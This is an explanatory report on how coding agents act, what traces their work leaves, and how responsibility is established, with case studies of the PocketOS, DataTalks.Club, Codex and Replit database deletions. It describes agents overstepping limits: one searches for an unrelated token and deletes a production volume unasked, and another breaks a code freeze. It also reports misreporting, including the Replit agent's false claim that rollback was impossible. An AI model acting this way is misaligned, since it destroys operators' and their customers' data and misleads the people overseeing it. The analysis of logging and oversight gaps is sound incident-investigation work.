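# Incidents involving deployed coding agents, and how responsibility for them is established

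## How a coding agent acts and what trace each step leaves

A coding agent is an AI model set up to write software and run commands on its own over many steps. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, write tests, change settings and publish new versions of websites, often with the programmers' own logins. Since 2025, coding agents have deleted databases and files, been involved in service outages, and acted against people who never used them. Working out who is responsible for such an incident depends on what records the agent's work left and who still has them.

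### The parts of an agent and the parties behind it

The model in a coding agent takes in text and produces text, so it needs a harness to do something like delete a file. The harness is the program that passes the model instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, describes Claude Code in its glossary as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of how OpenAI's counterpart, Codex, works, uses the word "harness" in the same way.

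The harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for requests. The most powerful is usually the shell, which can run any program installed on the computer. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent started in a user's terminal can run any command the user could. So unless someone adds restrictions, what the agent can do depends on what the user's machine can already do, however small the task. Much of that ability comes from credentials, which are keys, tokens and logins that let their holder act on a system.

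A coding agent's actions can involve several parties. The developer trained the model. The tool vendor supplies the harness and may also be the developer, as with Claude Code and Codex. The operator is the person or organisation that set the agent to work and gave it access. The platform provider runs the hosting or cloud service on which the agent acts. Outsiders have no dealings with the agent until it affects them.

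### One task, from instruction to result

In an invented example, a programmer at a public library asks a coding agent on her laptop to change Saturday's closing time on the website to five o'clock, run the tests, and put the result on staging. Staging is a copy of the site where the library tries changes before making them on production, the live site. A token from her login to the hosting company weeks ago is still on the laptop's disk, and it works for both staging and production.

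Her request is only a small part of what the model receives. According to Bolin, the Codex harness first assembles general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the limits on file and network access, any standing instructions from the user's configuration files, and the current folder, then adds her request. Claude Code also inserts its own context, and Anthropic warns that the agent may therefore follow a rule the user never wrote. An investigator needs all of this text to establish what the agent was told.

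Most of the trace a coding agent leaves is in the session transcript, the stored sequence of instructions, model output, tool calls and results from one run. Claude Code writes the transcript to a plain text file on the user's machine. Willison (2025), a software developer, reported that he had 379 megabytes of these files and complained that Claude Code deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes a setting. Anthropic also documents a command that purges a project's transcripts at once and a setting that stops Claude Code from writing them at all. Only ordinary file permissions protect the transcript, so anyone who controls the user's account on the machine can also edit it.

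The harness now sends the assembled text to the developer's servers, and the model's answer comes back in pieces. One piece may be a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Another is a tool call, which at this point is only a request to run a specific command in a specific folder, labeled with a reference number. In the library example, the first tool call might be a request to read the file that contains the opening hours.

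The programmer will probably never have the full reasoning trace. Codex receives a readable summary of it and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Bolin explains that for customers who have asked OpenAI to store none of their data, the company keeps the decryption key but not the text. Reading the trace later would therefore require both the customer's encrypted copy and OpenAI's key. Claude Code's exported logs also omit the model's thinking. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* states that the harness redacts it even from the most complete export.

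The request and the answer both pass through the developer's servers, so a second copy of the session may exist there. How long that copy is kept depends on the account. The retention periods below come from the local-file documentation already mentioned and from Anthropic's *Data usage* and *API and data retention*.

| Copy of a Claude Code session | Holder | Default lifetime | How it can be missing |
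|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript file on the laptop | Operator | 30 days | The user purges it, shortens the period or stops the harness writing it |
| Event log sent to a monitoring service | Operator's organisation | The organisation's choice | Nobody switched the export on |
| Prompts and outputs, business account | Developer | 30 days | The customer has a zero-retention agreement |
| Prompts and outputs, personal account | Developer | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training on them | The period has run out |
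| Local transcripts available through the Compliance API, an audit interface for organisations | Developer | 6 years | The session ran under zero retention |

These defaults have exceptions. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep it for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement. Some of its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, require 30-day retention, and customers need Anthropic's express permission to use them without it. The defaults are also less settled than a table suggests, because Anthropic describes 30 days as the standard setting but elsewhere on the same page tells API customers that, except with those models, it does not retain conversations by default. An operator relying on the developer's copy should therefore check the contract.

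Before running a tool call, the harness checks whether the call needs a person's consent. In Claude Code's manual mode, the programmer would have to approve every file edit and shell command. Recent versions start in auto mode, in which a classifier (a second automatic check) reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. In this mode, the library edit, the tests and the publishing command could all run without her approving any of them.

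Claude Code can export an event for every permission decision, and the event includes the decision's source. One value means that the user chose "Yes" at a prompt. Another, "config", means that the harness decided without asking. The reason could be a company policy, a project setting, the permission mode, a tool that counts as inherently safe, or a rule or permission that the user granted earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that the event does not show which of these applied. Suppose that on Monday a user clicked "yes, and don't ask again" for a hosting company's publishing command. When the same command runs on Thursday, the event's source is "config", as it would be if her employer had allowed the command. An investigator could often work out the reason from the settings files, if a copy from that Thursday still exists.

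A step may leave no event, because the harness exports events only if the operator turns export on. Even then, it redacts prompts and command details by default. A settings file in a code repository can also turn the event log off, unless a higher-priority setting keeps it on.

Once the call is approved, the harness executes it. Claude Code saves a snapshot of the page with the opening hours before editing it, so the programmer could undo the edit in seconds. Anthropic states that the harness cannot do the same for databases, deployments and other remote systems, and publishing to staging changes a remote system. To publish, the command on her laptop sends the hosting company a request with her token attached. The company's server checks the token, carries out the request and records in its own audit log which credential did what and when.

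The line in the platform's audit log deserves more weight than the other traces as proof that the action took place. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) objects to conventional logging because the party whose conduct is in question writes, stores and displays the record. That objection applies fully to a transcript on the operator's laptop, but less to a platform's audit log unless the platform's own conduct is in dispute. The platform also decides how much of the request to preserve and how long to keep the line, so the line can disappear.

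The result of each command goes back to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call. The programmer reads that Saturday's closing time is now five o'clock and that the change is on staging. This message appears beside the commands and their output in the transcript, but it is a different kind of evidence, because the model would have produced it in the same way if the publishing command had gone to production.

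A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Both Codex and Claude Code do this automatically, and Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If the programmer had typed "never touch production" at the start of the day, the transcript would prove that she gave the instruction. Investigators would also need a record of when the harness summarised the conversation and what the summary contained to determine whether the instruction was still in the text the model received at four in the afternoon.

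### Why the platform's log names the operator

The hosting company's log attributes the library's update to the programmer, although the logging system worked correctly. The server received her valid token, and nothing in the request showed whether she had typed the command or a model had produced it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* states that an agent's action with a person's credential is indistinguishable from that person's own in every downstream log.

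An investigator can often tell whether the agent or the programmer acted by matching times. If the platform's log has a publication at 15:04 and the transcript has a tool call with the same command at 15:04, the agent did it. Anthropic offers organisations a more reliable way to match records. Its *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* states that the Compliance API ties every session to an individual user. Without any session record, the platform's log points only to the programmer, so an agent's act looks like hers. If she had typed a ruinous command herself, she could also blame the agent, with little to contradict her.

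Version history can sometimes show that an agent made a change. When Claude Code records a change in a code repository, it adds a line naming itself as co-author. Users can switch that line off, so a change without it may still be the agent's.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya, Dissanayaka and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets login standards, describes the present practice as impersonation and recommends replacing it with delegation. Under delegation, the agent would present its own credential, with proof of which person had authorised it and for what. The platform's log could then record both the agent's name and the person's.

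When an agent has its own identity, the log can identify the agent but not the person who called on it. Claude Tag, a form of Claude that staff call on from a shared chat channel, works under one identity for the whole organisation. Anthropic tells administrators not to rely on the user fields in its logs to find out who called on it.

Mishra and Sharad (2026) formalise this second gap in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. Both work at Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or a service to an agent. Let *E* be the set of logged events and *D* the set of delegations. The investigator wants the relation *R* ⊆ *D* × *E* that assigns each event to the delegation under which it ran. Their proposition is that if no logged attribute encodes the delegation, at least two different relations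 fit the same log, so the investigator cannot determine *R* from the log. For example, if the library's programmer and a colleague both have tasks running on one shared agent when it publishes to production, the entry in such a log fits either person's delegation equally well.

The proof is almost immediate because its premise removes the field that would show which delegation each event belongs to. The paper's example is wrong as printed, because its two supposedly different assignments give the first delegation the same three events. Moving any one of those events to the other delegation in just one assignment fixes it. The paper's more practical claim is that ordinary audit logs lack this field and that session numbers are a poor substitute, since one delegation can run across several sessions after retries and an agent can start other agents with their own sessions. Mishra and Sharad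 propose that a gateway label every tool call with its delegation as the call happens. The label would not show why the agent acted, and an investigator can usually manage without it when only one person was running one agent.

### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose the agent working on the library's task had published a half-finished page over the live catalogue. The question of who was responsible could mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

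Asking who is responsible may mean asking what caused the harm. The publishing command caused it directly. The model output that requested the command, the harness that ran it, the token that worked in both places, and perhaps a loosely worded request all contributed. Transcripts and audit logs are the right evidence for establishing these causes. An agent can be a cause in this sense without anyone having been at fault.

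An inquiry may ask who had both the duty and the power to prevent the harm. The programmer could have used a token limited to staging, if the hosting company offered one. The tool vendor could have made the harness stop and ask before publishing anything. The developer could perhaps have trained the model to check its target first. The library's readers could have done nothing. The evidence on this question is in settings, defaults, warnings and what each party already knew, and logs of the action add little. There is also no agreement on which duty belongs to whom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes one division for the narrower task of making agents traceable. Developers build the systems that issue credentials to agents, the organisations that deploy agents manage those credentials, and cloud platforms tie each credential to its intended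 environment so that it fails anywhere else. This is guidance, so ignoring it does not in itself break a law.

Or it may ask who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to compensate or can face a penalty. Contract and statute decide this, and the answer can differ from the other two. A company may owe compensation for harm it could not have foreseen. It may also owe nothing for harm it could easily have prevented, if its terms of service exclude the claim.

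### Four questions for each case

Keeping these senses apart gives four questions to put to any incident:

1. What was done? The answer is a list of commands and effects, best drawn from the system on which the agent acted.
2. Which agent did it, and on whose authority? This takes a link between the platform's log and a particular session, and between that session and a person.
3. Who could have prevented it? Here the state of permissions, defaults and backups before the event matters more than the event itself.
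4. Who must repair it? Someone may repair the damage out of goodwill or to protect a reputation, so the fact that a company restored the data does not show that it had to.

In a given case, some of these questions may have a firm answer while others have none. For example, a platform can prove that a database disappeared at a given minute even when nobody can establish whether a person or an agent sent the command.

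*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident broadly, as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm, and that definition works well enough here. Incidents from ordinary use come first because the operator had a real task, real credentials and something to lose. This report includes tests only where their records are unusually full, and always labels them as tests, because testers choose the task and may remove safeguards on purpose.

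## Accounts by users who lost data

The person using the agent is often the first to describe an incident publicly. Users have the session transcript and know what they have lost. They may also want to write quickly to get help from the companies involved or to warn other customers. The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is unusually useful because the user published a long description the next day and the hosting company answered it in detail, so readers can check each account against the other.

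### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Most public knowledge of the deletion comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X on 25 April 2026. PocketOS was using an agent in Cursor, a code editor with its own harness, and the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The hosting company Railway ran the database. PocketOS was therefore the operator, Cursor the tool vendor, Anthropic the developer and Railway the platform provider.

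According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch, presumably a password or key that did not match the system it was for. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is the cloud version of a disk. Crane does not explain why that would help. The mismatch may have involved a database password. Some common database setups read the password from the settings only when they start on an empty disk, so wiping the disk makes the database accept a new one.

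To delete the volume, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and he writes that nobody at the company knew it could do anything else. The agent sent a single request containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's server deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation.

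Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds, a figure that appeared in several headlines, but he does not say what that time includes. A single API request rarely takes that long, so the nine seconds may include some of the steps before the request.

The volume's backups disappeared from view along with the volume, so PocketOS restored the newest copy Crane could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to pick up cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing his newest customers, but their accounts did not exist in the restored database.

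Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, and it answered with a list of the rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, though the press called it a confession.

### What the companies answered

*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports a statement that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, gave ABC News. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that had been granted a token with full permissions and had called an old part of the API that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. The word "granted" is doubtful, because Crane writes that the agent found the token, and Railway says the same in its longer reply.

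Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, published that reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, three days after Crane's post. It confirms the main point of Crane's account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately, with no undo option. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions. Abdelwahab also conceded that the process for creating a token did not make clear how much access each kind gave. The tech site Tom's Hardware read the reply as an apparent admission of some culpability, which seems fair.

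Abdelwahab contradicted Crane on two points. Crane had written that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment such as staging. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Crane had also written that Railway keeps a volume's backups inside the volume, so both are lost together. Abdelwahab answered that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite for every customer.

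Crane had a decent reason for his belief about the backups, since he quoted Railway's own documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Even after the correction, ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, an article based on an interview with Crane some weeks later, repeated the claim that the backups were stored inside the volume and lost with it.

Leib reported that ABC News had asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and printed no answer from either. Accounts of Cursor's role as the tool vendor and Anthropic's as the model developer therefore come almost entirely from what a customer and a hosting company wrote.

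### The date, the task and the recovered data

Crane's account indicates that the deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane says it happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) also give 24 April. Some reports say "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and the error probably comes from the date of Crane's post. Leib's article puts the deletion itself on Saturday and wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.

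No published account gives the instruction that the agent was working on. Crane calls it a routine task in staging, and ServiceNow also describes it as routine. Crane showed ServiceNow's interviewer the session log on camera, but the article does not quote the request. The wording matters because "Get staging working again, whatever it takes" and "tell me why this login fails" are both routine requests, but an agent that deletes a disk after the first has strayed less far from its instructions than one that does so after the second. Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database, which is consistent with either wording. He could hardly have known this except from Crane.

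When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he had three-month-old data and no answer from Railway on whether anything newer survived. By Sunday, according to Leib, he wrote that the data had come back. Abdelwahab states that PocketOS has all its data again. Railway recovered the data, apparently from backups that had existed throughout, but neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab specifies when the restored copy was made or whether it came from the customer's scheduled backups or the offsite disaster copies. A backup doesn't include data that arrived after it was made, so "all" may leave out the last minutes or hours of Friday. PocketOS also had to merge the recovered records with whatever its customers had entered in the meantime.

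Crane and Cooper both said recovery took 30 minutes, counting from when they made contact with each other. The rental firms had been without their records since Friday afternoon.

It is unclear when that contact took place. In his post, Crane writes that he notified Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quotes Cooper's reply that such a thing "1000% shouldn't be possible". Later in the post, he complains that Cooper has not personally responded in public. After the recovery, he praised Cooper for stepping in the moment he found out. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Cooper's first reply was a passing remark and he learned only later how serious the loss was. The timing determines how much of the lost weekend was due to the deletion and how much to slow support at Railway. The timestamps on the public posts and Railway's support messages would resolve this.

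### Who did what, and who could have stopped it

The action itself is the best-established part of the case. Crane published the command, and Abdelwahab reprinted it. Abdelwahab's copy is weaker confirmation than it looks, because he introduces it as the command at the centre of Crane's post and cuts off the volume's ID at the same place. But he adds that the request carried a valid token, that the token covered the whole account, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway could get these facts from its own systems and had nothing to gain by inventing them.

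The agent wrote afterwards that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID. Sample code for delayed deletion in an earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab acts on a "volume instance", whereas the agent's request named a "volume". If one volume can have an instance in each environment, a request meant for staging would also reach production, and a person could easily make the same mistake. Neither Crane nor Railway has confirmed this.

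The evidence that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 sent the request comes only from Crane, who showed the session log on camera. Railway's records could tie the request only to PocketOS's token. Cursor or Anthropic could have confirmed the session from their own records, if they kept any, but neither has done so publicly. There is no particular reason to doubt Crane, who gained little by describing how his own token destroyed his own database. He had given the agent permission to work in staging. The token, which he had made for web addresses, also allowed the agent to delete production, but nobody had told it to do so.

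The question of who could have prevented the loss has an answer for each of the four parties.

PocketOS kept a powerful, long-lasting token in an ordinary file that the agent could read. Crane says the company would never have stored it there had it known what the token could do. The Daily WTF, a website about programming blunders, asked why the token was in the code at all. PocketOS's last independent copy of the data was also three months old, although the documentation Crane quotes warned that deleting a volume also deletes its backups. Crane does not mention Cursor's approval settings. ServiceNow writes that the agent did not ask for permission, so the harness must have let the command run without a prompt. It is not on record whether that was Cursor's default or a setting someone at PocketOS had chosen.

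Cursor supplied the harness that ran the command. Crane quotes its documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which would alter or destroy production systems. If that promise was made and no guardrail fired, Cursor owes an explanation, though it could simply be that a setting was switched off. Crane puts more emphasis on the written rules that the agent broke, some in Cursor's general instructions and some in PocketOS's own project file. The agent quoted two of them back to him. One forbids guessing, and the agent admitted it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The other forbids destructive commands in git, the program that keeps a project's version history. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the second rule as quoted did not cover it, although a sensible reader would see the rule's purpose. According to ServiceNow, the project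 file contained the rule against guessing and a general ban on running destructive commands unless the user requested them. Under either account, the model received these rules as text, and nothing in the harness enforced them.

Anthropic trained the model that chose to look for a token and to delete a volume on a guess. Crane promised to write separately about the model's share of responsibility. ServiceNow writes that the model did not fail and that everything around it did. This claim calls for caution because ServiceNow sells a product for controlling what surrounds the model. The argument is also odd, since the evidence it offers that the model worked is that the model could state the rules perfectly after breaking them. If the model had reported the mismatch and waited for an answer, the other safeguards would not have been needed. Crane's post does not show whether Anthropic could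 reasonably have prevented this. That would require knowing how often Claude Opus 4.6 does the same thing in the same situation, which cannot be estimated from one session.

Railway had the clearest warning. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume and asked on Railway's support forum for any restore point. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee answered that `volumeDelete` is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applies only to deletions through the dashboard. The reply carries no exact date, but it describes the API as it was before Railway changed it that month. So at least some of Railway's staff knew of the gap and regarded it as documented behaviour. Railway had already built the delay, as Abdelwahab's earlier post describes, and only had to extend it to the API. It did so within days after Crane's post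 had drawn millions of readers.

There is little on record about who must repair the damage. Railway restored the data, but neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper said that it had a duty to do so. Cursor and Anthropic have publicly offered nothing. PocketOS lost data, but it also had customers who lost their bookings through no action of their own, and Crane spent a day repairing what he could. He wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, though what a business is legally entitled to for lost data is a separate question from who lost it.

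The outcomes of the two Railway deletions are also hard to reconcile. The forum customer was told that the deletion was permanent, yet Railway recovered PocketOS's volume within half an hour of a conversation with its chief executive. The disaster backups that Abdelwahab describes exist for every customer, even those who set up none of their own. The cases may have differed technically. If they didn't, "permanent" meant only that Railway did not promise to recover the data, even though the data was still on its disks, and publicity explains why Railway recovered PocketOS's volume.

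### Would one change have saved the data?

Crane calls the incident a failure of Cursor, Railway and backup design, and ServiceNow describes a stack of tools in which each relied on another to catch mistakes. Only some of these failures were necessary for the loss to happen.

| Change | Who could have made it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports the mismatch and stops | Anthropic, through training | No deletion |
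| The harness asks a person before running the command | Cursor, or PocketOS in its settings | No deletion, if the person reads the request closely and refuses |
| The token is out of the agent's reach | PocketOS | No deletion, unless another working credential was on the machine |
| The token covers one project and one environment | PocketOS, with clearer choices from Railway | Uncertain |
| The token covers web addresses only | Railway | No deletion |
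| The API wants a second, confirming request | Railway | Perhaps none |
| The API waits 48 hours before deleting | Railway | PocketOS undoes the deletion |
| A recent backup exists with another company | PocketOS | The deletion happens, and PocketOS loses only the newest records |

The narrower token is the surprising entry because Abdelwahab's reply proposes it as the remedy. His project tokens limit where a token works, but he mentions no limit on what it can do there. PocketOS needed its token to manage its services' web addresses, and the addresses customers use belong to production. The narrowest project token that could do that job would therefore have been a production token. It would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but by Abdelwahab's description it could still have deleted the production volume. Crane was wrong that Railway had no scoped tokens, but he was right that this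 kind of token could not be limited by type of operation, which was the limit he needed. Soon afterwards, a customer, sungkhum, asked about Railway's plans in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* One person replied that anyone who kept production keys out of random files would be fine, while others still wanted narrower tokens.

A confirmation step has a similar weakness. If Railway's API had required the volume's name as confirmation, an agent trying to delete the volume could have sent the name in its next request. Crane recognized this and asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Even then, a person who believed the agent was cleaning up staging might well have approved the request, because it showed an ID made of letters and digits, with nothing to mark it as production.

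The table also mixes permanent loss of data with temporary loss of access. Railway had usable backups all along, so even with all of these failures, PocketOS and its customers lost access to the database for a weekend but did not lose it permanently. The list should therefore also include a faster search for backups by Railway's staff, a change that does not involve an agent. If they had found the backups within 30 minutes of Crane's first message on Friday, the rental firms would have had their bookings on Saturday morning.

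Several parties could each have prevented the harm, but that does not make them equally responsible. Adding an existing 48-hour delay to one more route took Railway a few days' work. Training a model never to guess would be much harder for Anthropic. Railway also knew about its gap, whereas PocketOS, if Crane is right, did not know what its token could do.

### DataTalks.Club

A few weeks earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost a production database to an agent and reached the opposite conclusion about who was at fault. He published his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community of more than 100,000 people learning about data, and its course site kept homework and other records on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He was using Claude Code to move a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS.

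Both sites depended on Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file and compares the description with that file. The command `terraform plan` lists the proposed changes, and `terraform apply` makes them. If the state file is missing or wrong, Terraform can wrongly treat a live system as new or as something to remove. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Claude Code then erased the network, the services and the database during what should have been a clean-up.

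Grigorev lost two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him get the data back in about a day.

Many of the useful details in Grigorev's account count against him. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Claude had advised him against putting the two sites on shared infrastructure, but he did so anyway. He also wrote that he let Claude Code run `plan` and then `apply` instead of going through the plan himself. Readers focused on that sentence in *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, a discussion that dsr12 (2026) opened on a programmers' forum. One pointed out that the two commands are separate so that somebody can read the list of planned changes before anything happens, and that it makes no difference whether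 a person or an agent types them. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev took responsibility for the episode and called it embarrassing because he teaches Terraform.

His account is far more useful than Crane's for understanding how the loss could have been prevented, because it includes the warning he declined and the check he skipped. These details are more credible because people seldom invent facts that make them look careless. Claude's warning also counts in Anthropic's favour, and he had no reason to help the company by reporting it. It counts only to a limited extent, however, because the warning concerned the design of the two sites, and the same agent later ran the command that destroyed one of them.

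In both cases, an agent with its user's own access deleted a production database while working on something else, the backups seemed to go with it, and the hosting company recovered the data. Yet Crane blamed two vendors, while Grigorev blamed himself. This is partly because Grigorev had given his agent the tool that could destroy the site, whereas Crane's agent found one itself. Their circumstances when writing also contributed to the difference. Crane was in the middle of a crisis, out of patience with Railway and already talking to lawyers. Grigorev had his data back and was explaining a lesson to readers who follow him for such lessons. Someone who read only the blame in each account, without the commands, would get two very different ideas of what coding agents do.

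### Deleting through a folder link

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent on a Windows computer to clear out a temporary folder. The agent does so, which also deletes his photographs on another disk because the folder contained a link to them.

On Windows, what looks like an ordinary folder can be a link to a folder elsewhere, even on another disk. Programmers use such links to avoid keeping two copies of large files. Some delete commands remove only the link, but others delete everything in the folder it leads to. If an agent uses the second kind to clear a temporary folder that contains a link, it can empty a folder it never named, and the command in its transcript will look harmless. To discover the mistake, an investigator needs to know which links existed and where they led when the command ran, as well as the command itself.

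In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes losing about 240 gigabytes to Codex, including most of a downloads folder, source code and game files. He had earlier redirected his Windows folders for downloads, documents and videos from the C: drive to the D: drive, which had more room. He says he was using GPT-5.4 to write a small command-line program modelled on Microsoft's PowerShell. He also recalls asking the agent to move source code from C:, where it had downloaded it, to D:, so it was working on the same drive as his redirected folders. This is one person's account, but a reader can try the same folder setup, and OpenAI could look for the session.

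### How far a user's word reaches

Crane's post is the only one of these accounts that another party answered point by point, so it offers a rough test of what users get right. He was accurate about what happened on his side (the command, the token, the order of events and what his customers could no longer see) but less accurate about Railway's. He wrote that backups sat inside the volume, that tokens had no scopes, and that Railway's silence meant either that the data was gone or that the company had no real means of recovery. Abdelwahab corrected the first two claims, and the recovery disproved the third. All three mistakes made Railway look worse, but they may have been honest ones, since Crane was working from Railway's documentation and had waited more than a day for an answer.

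This is roughly what one would expect, given which records users can see. They can copy commands and their results from a transcript, but they can't see the state of a hosting company's backups or what Cursor or Anthropic stored about the session. Users also tend to describe these systems most confidently in the first days after the loss, when they know least about them.

Users do know what instructions they gave, which approval settings they chose and what they had decided about backups, but an angry author has little reason to mention any of this. Readers can at least check whether an account includes these details. If it gives the commands in full but leaves out the request that started them, as Crane's does, the author's verdict on the agent deserves less trust than the description of the damage.

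These accounts also cannot show how common such losses are, because users rarely post about sessions in which an agent met a credential mismatch and asked what to do. Attention is a poor guide too. Leib counted more than 6.8 million views for Crane's post within days, while the forum customer who lost a volume eleven days earlier got one reply. The AI Incident Database lists three press reports for the PocketOS deletion, but at least two of them retell Crane's post and are not independent accounts. Crane tried to show a pattern at Cursor by citing a user whose dissertation disappeared, a deletion said to have cost $57,000, and a bug in December 2025 that Cursor acknowledged after an agent had run commands against an explicit order to stop. If those reports are accurate, the PocketOS deletion was not unique, but they do not establish how often such deletions happen.

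## The agent's own explanation as evidence

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote a list of the rules it had broken, and Crane published the list as a confession. Nine months earlier, an agent on Replit, a service for building apps in a web browser, had written a longer admission. One claim in that admission was easy to test and proved false.

### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was trying "vibe coding", which means describing an app to an AI system and letting it write the code, and he posted about it almost daily. His project was a front end for a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, reproduces the opening of a Fast Company article about the project. The agent, the app and the database all ran on Replit, so Replit was both the tool vendor and the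 platform provider, and presumably had records of the session and the database.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. Software companies can enforce a freeze by withdrawing permissions, but Replit had no way to enforce one, according to *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account from Lemkin's company, SaaStr. Lemkin could only type the freeze as an instruction. The account says he gave eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin giving the same number in a video, but directly after complaining that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The session transcript would show which instruction he had repeated eleven times.

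When Lemkin returned to the project, the agent did not at first mention any command. According to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025), it wrote that the system had worked when he last logged in, "but now the database appears empty". Later it wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked", according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. The command runs a script in the project, and scripts with that name usually change a database's tables to match a description in the code. The agent added that, in this case, it had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones.

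Most reports say the deletion removed records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. These figures come from the agent's admission, which *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (Tom's Hardware) quotes as "1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies". SaaStr later presented the same figures as its own. Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, and it answered 95.

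The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. It said it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

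SaaStr describes the agent's false claim about the rollback as deception and writes that it nearly prevented the recovery, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. Missing information is the simpler explanation, since the agent would have needed to know the right answer to lie about it.

The evidence for a cover-up is also weaker than the headlines suggest. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) says the agent invented reports and user data to hide the deletion. But The Register places Lemkin's complaints about fake data and reports before the deletion, when he thought the agent was hiding bugs. That leaves only the agent's first message about an empty database. The agent could have been concealing the deletion, or the model may no longer have had the earlier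 command in the text it was working from.

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, and that this should never have been possible. The agent could do it because the preview and the live app shared one database, which SaaStr says nobody there had suspected. Replit began giving the two separate databases automatically, let the agent read Replit's documentation, and promised easier restores and a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. SaaStr welcomed most of these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. *Production databases*, part of Replit's current documentation, describes a separate production database for each published app.

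According to NDTV, Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Lemkin had begun posting the agent's explanation on X two days earlier, but Replit apparently had not finished working out what happened.

### What the admission leaves unclear

Masad's post is much better evidence that the agent deleted the data than the agent's own admission, because Replit could check its systems and had no reason to falsely accuse its own product. The post does not confirm the rest of what the agent wrote, some of which is odd.

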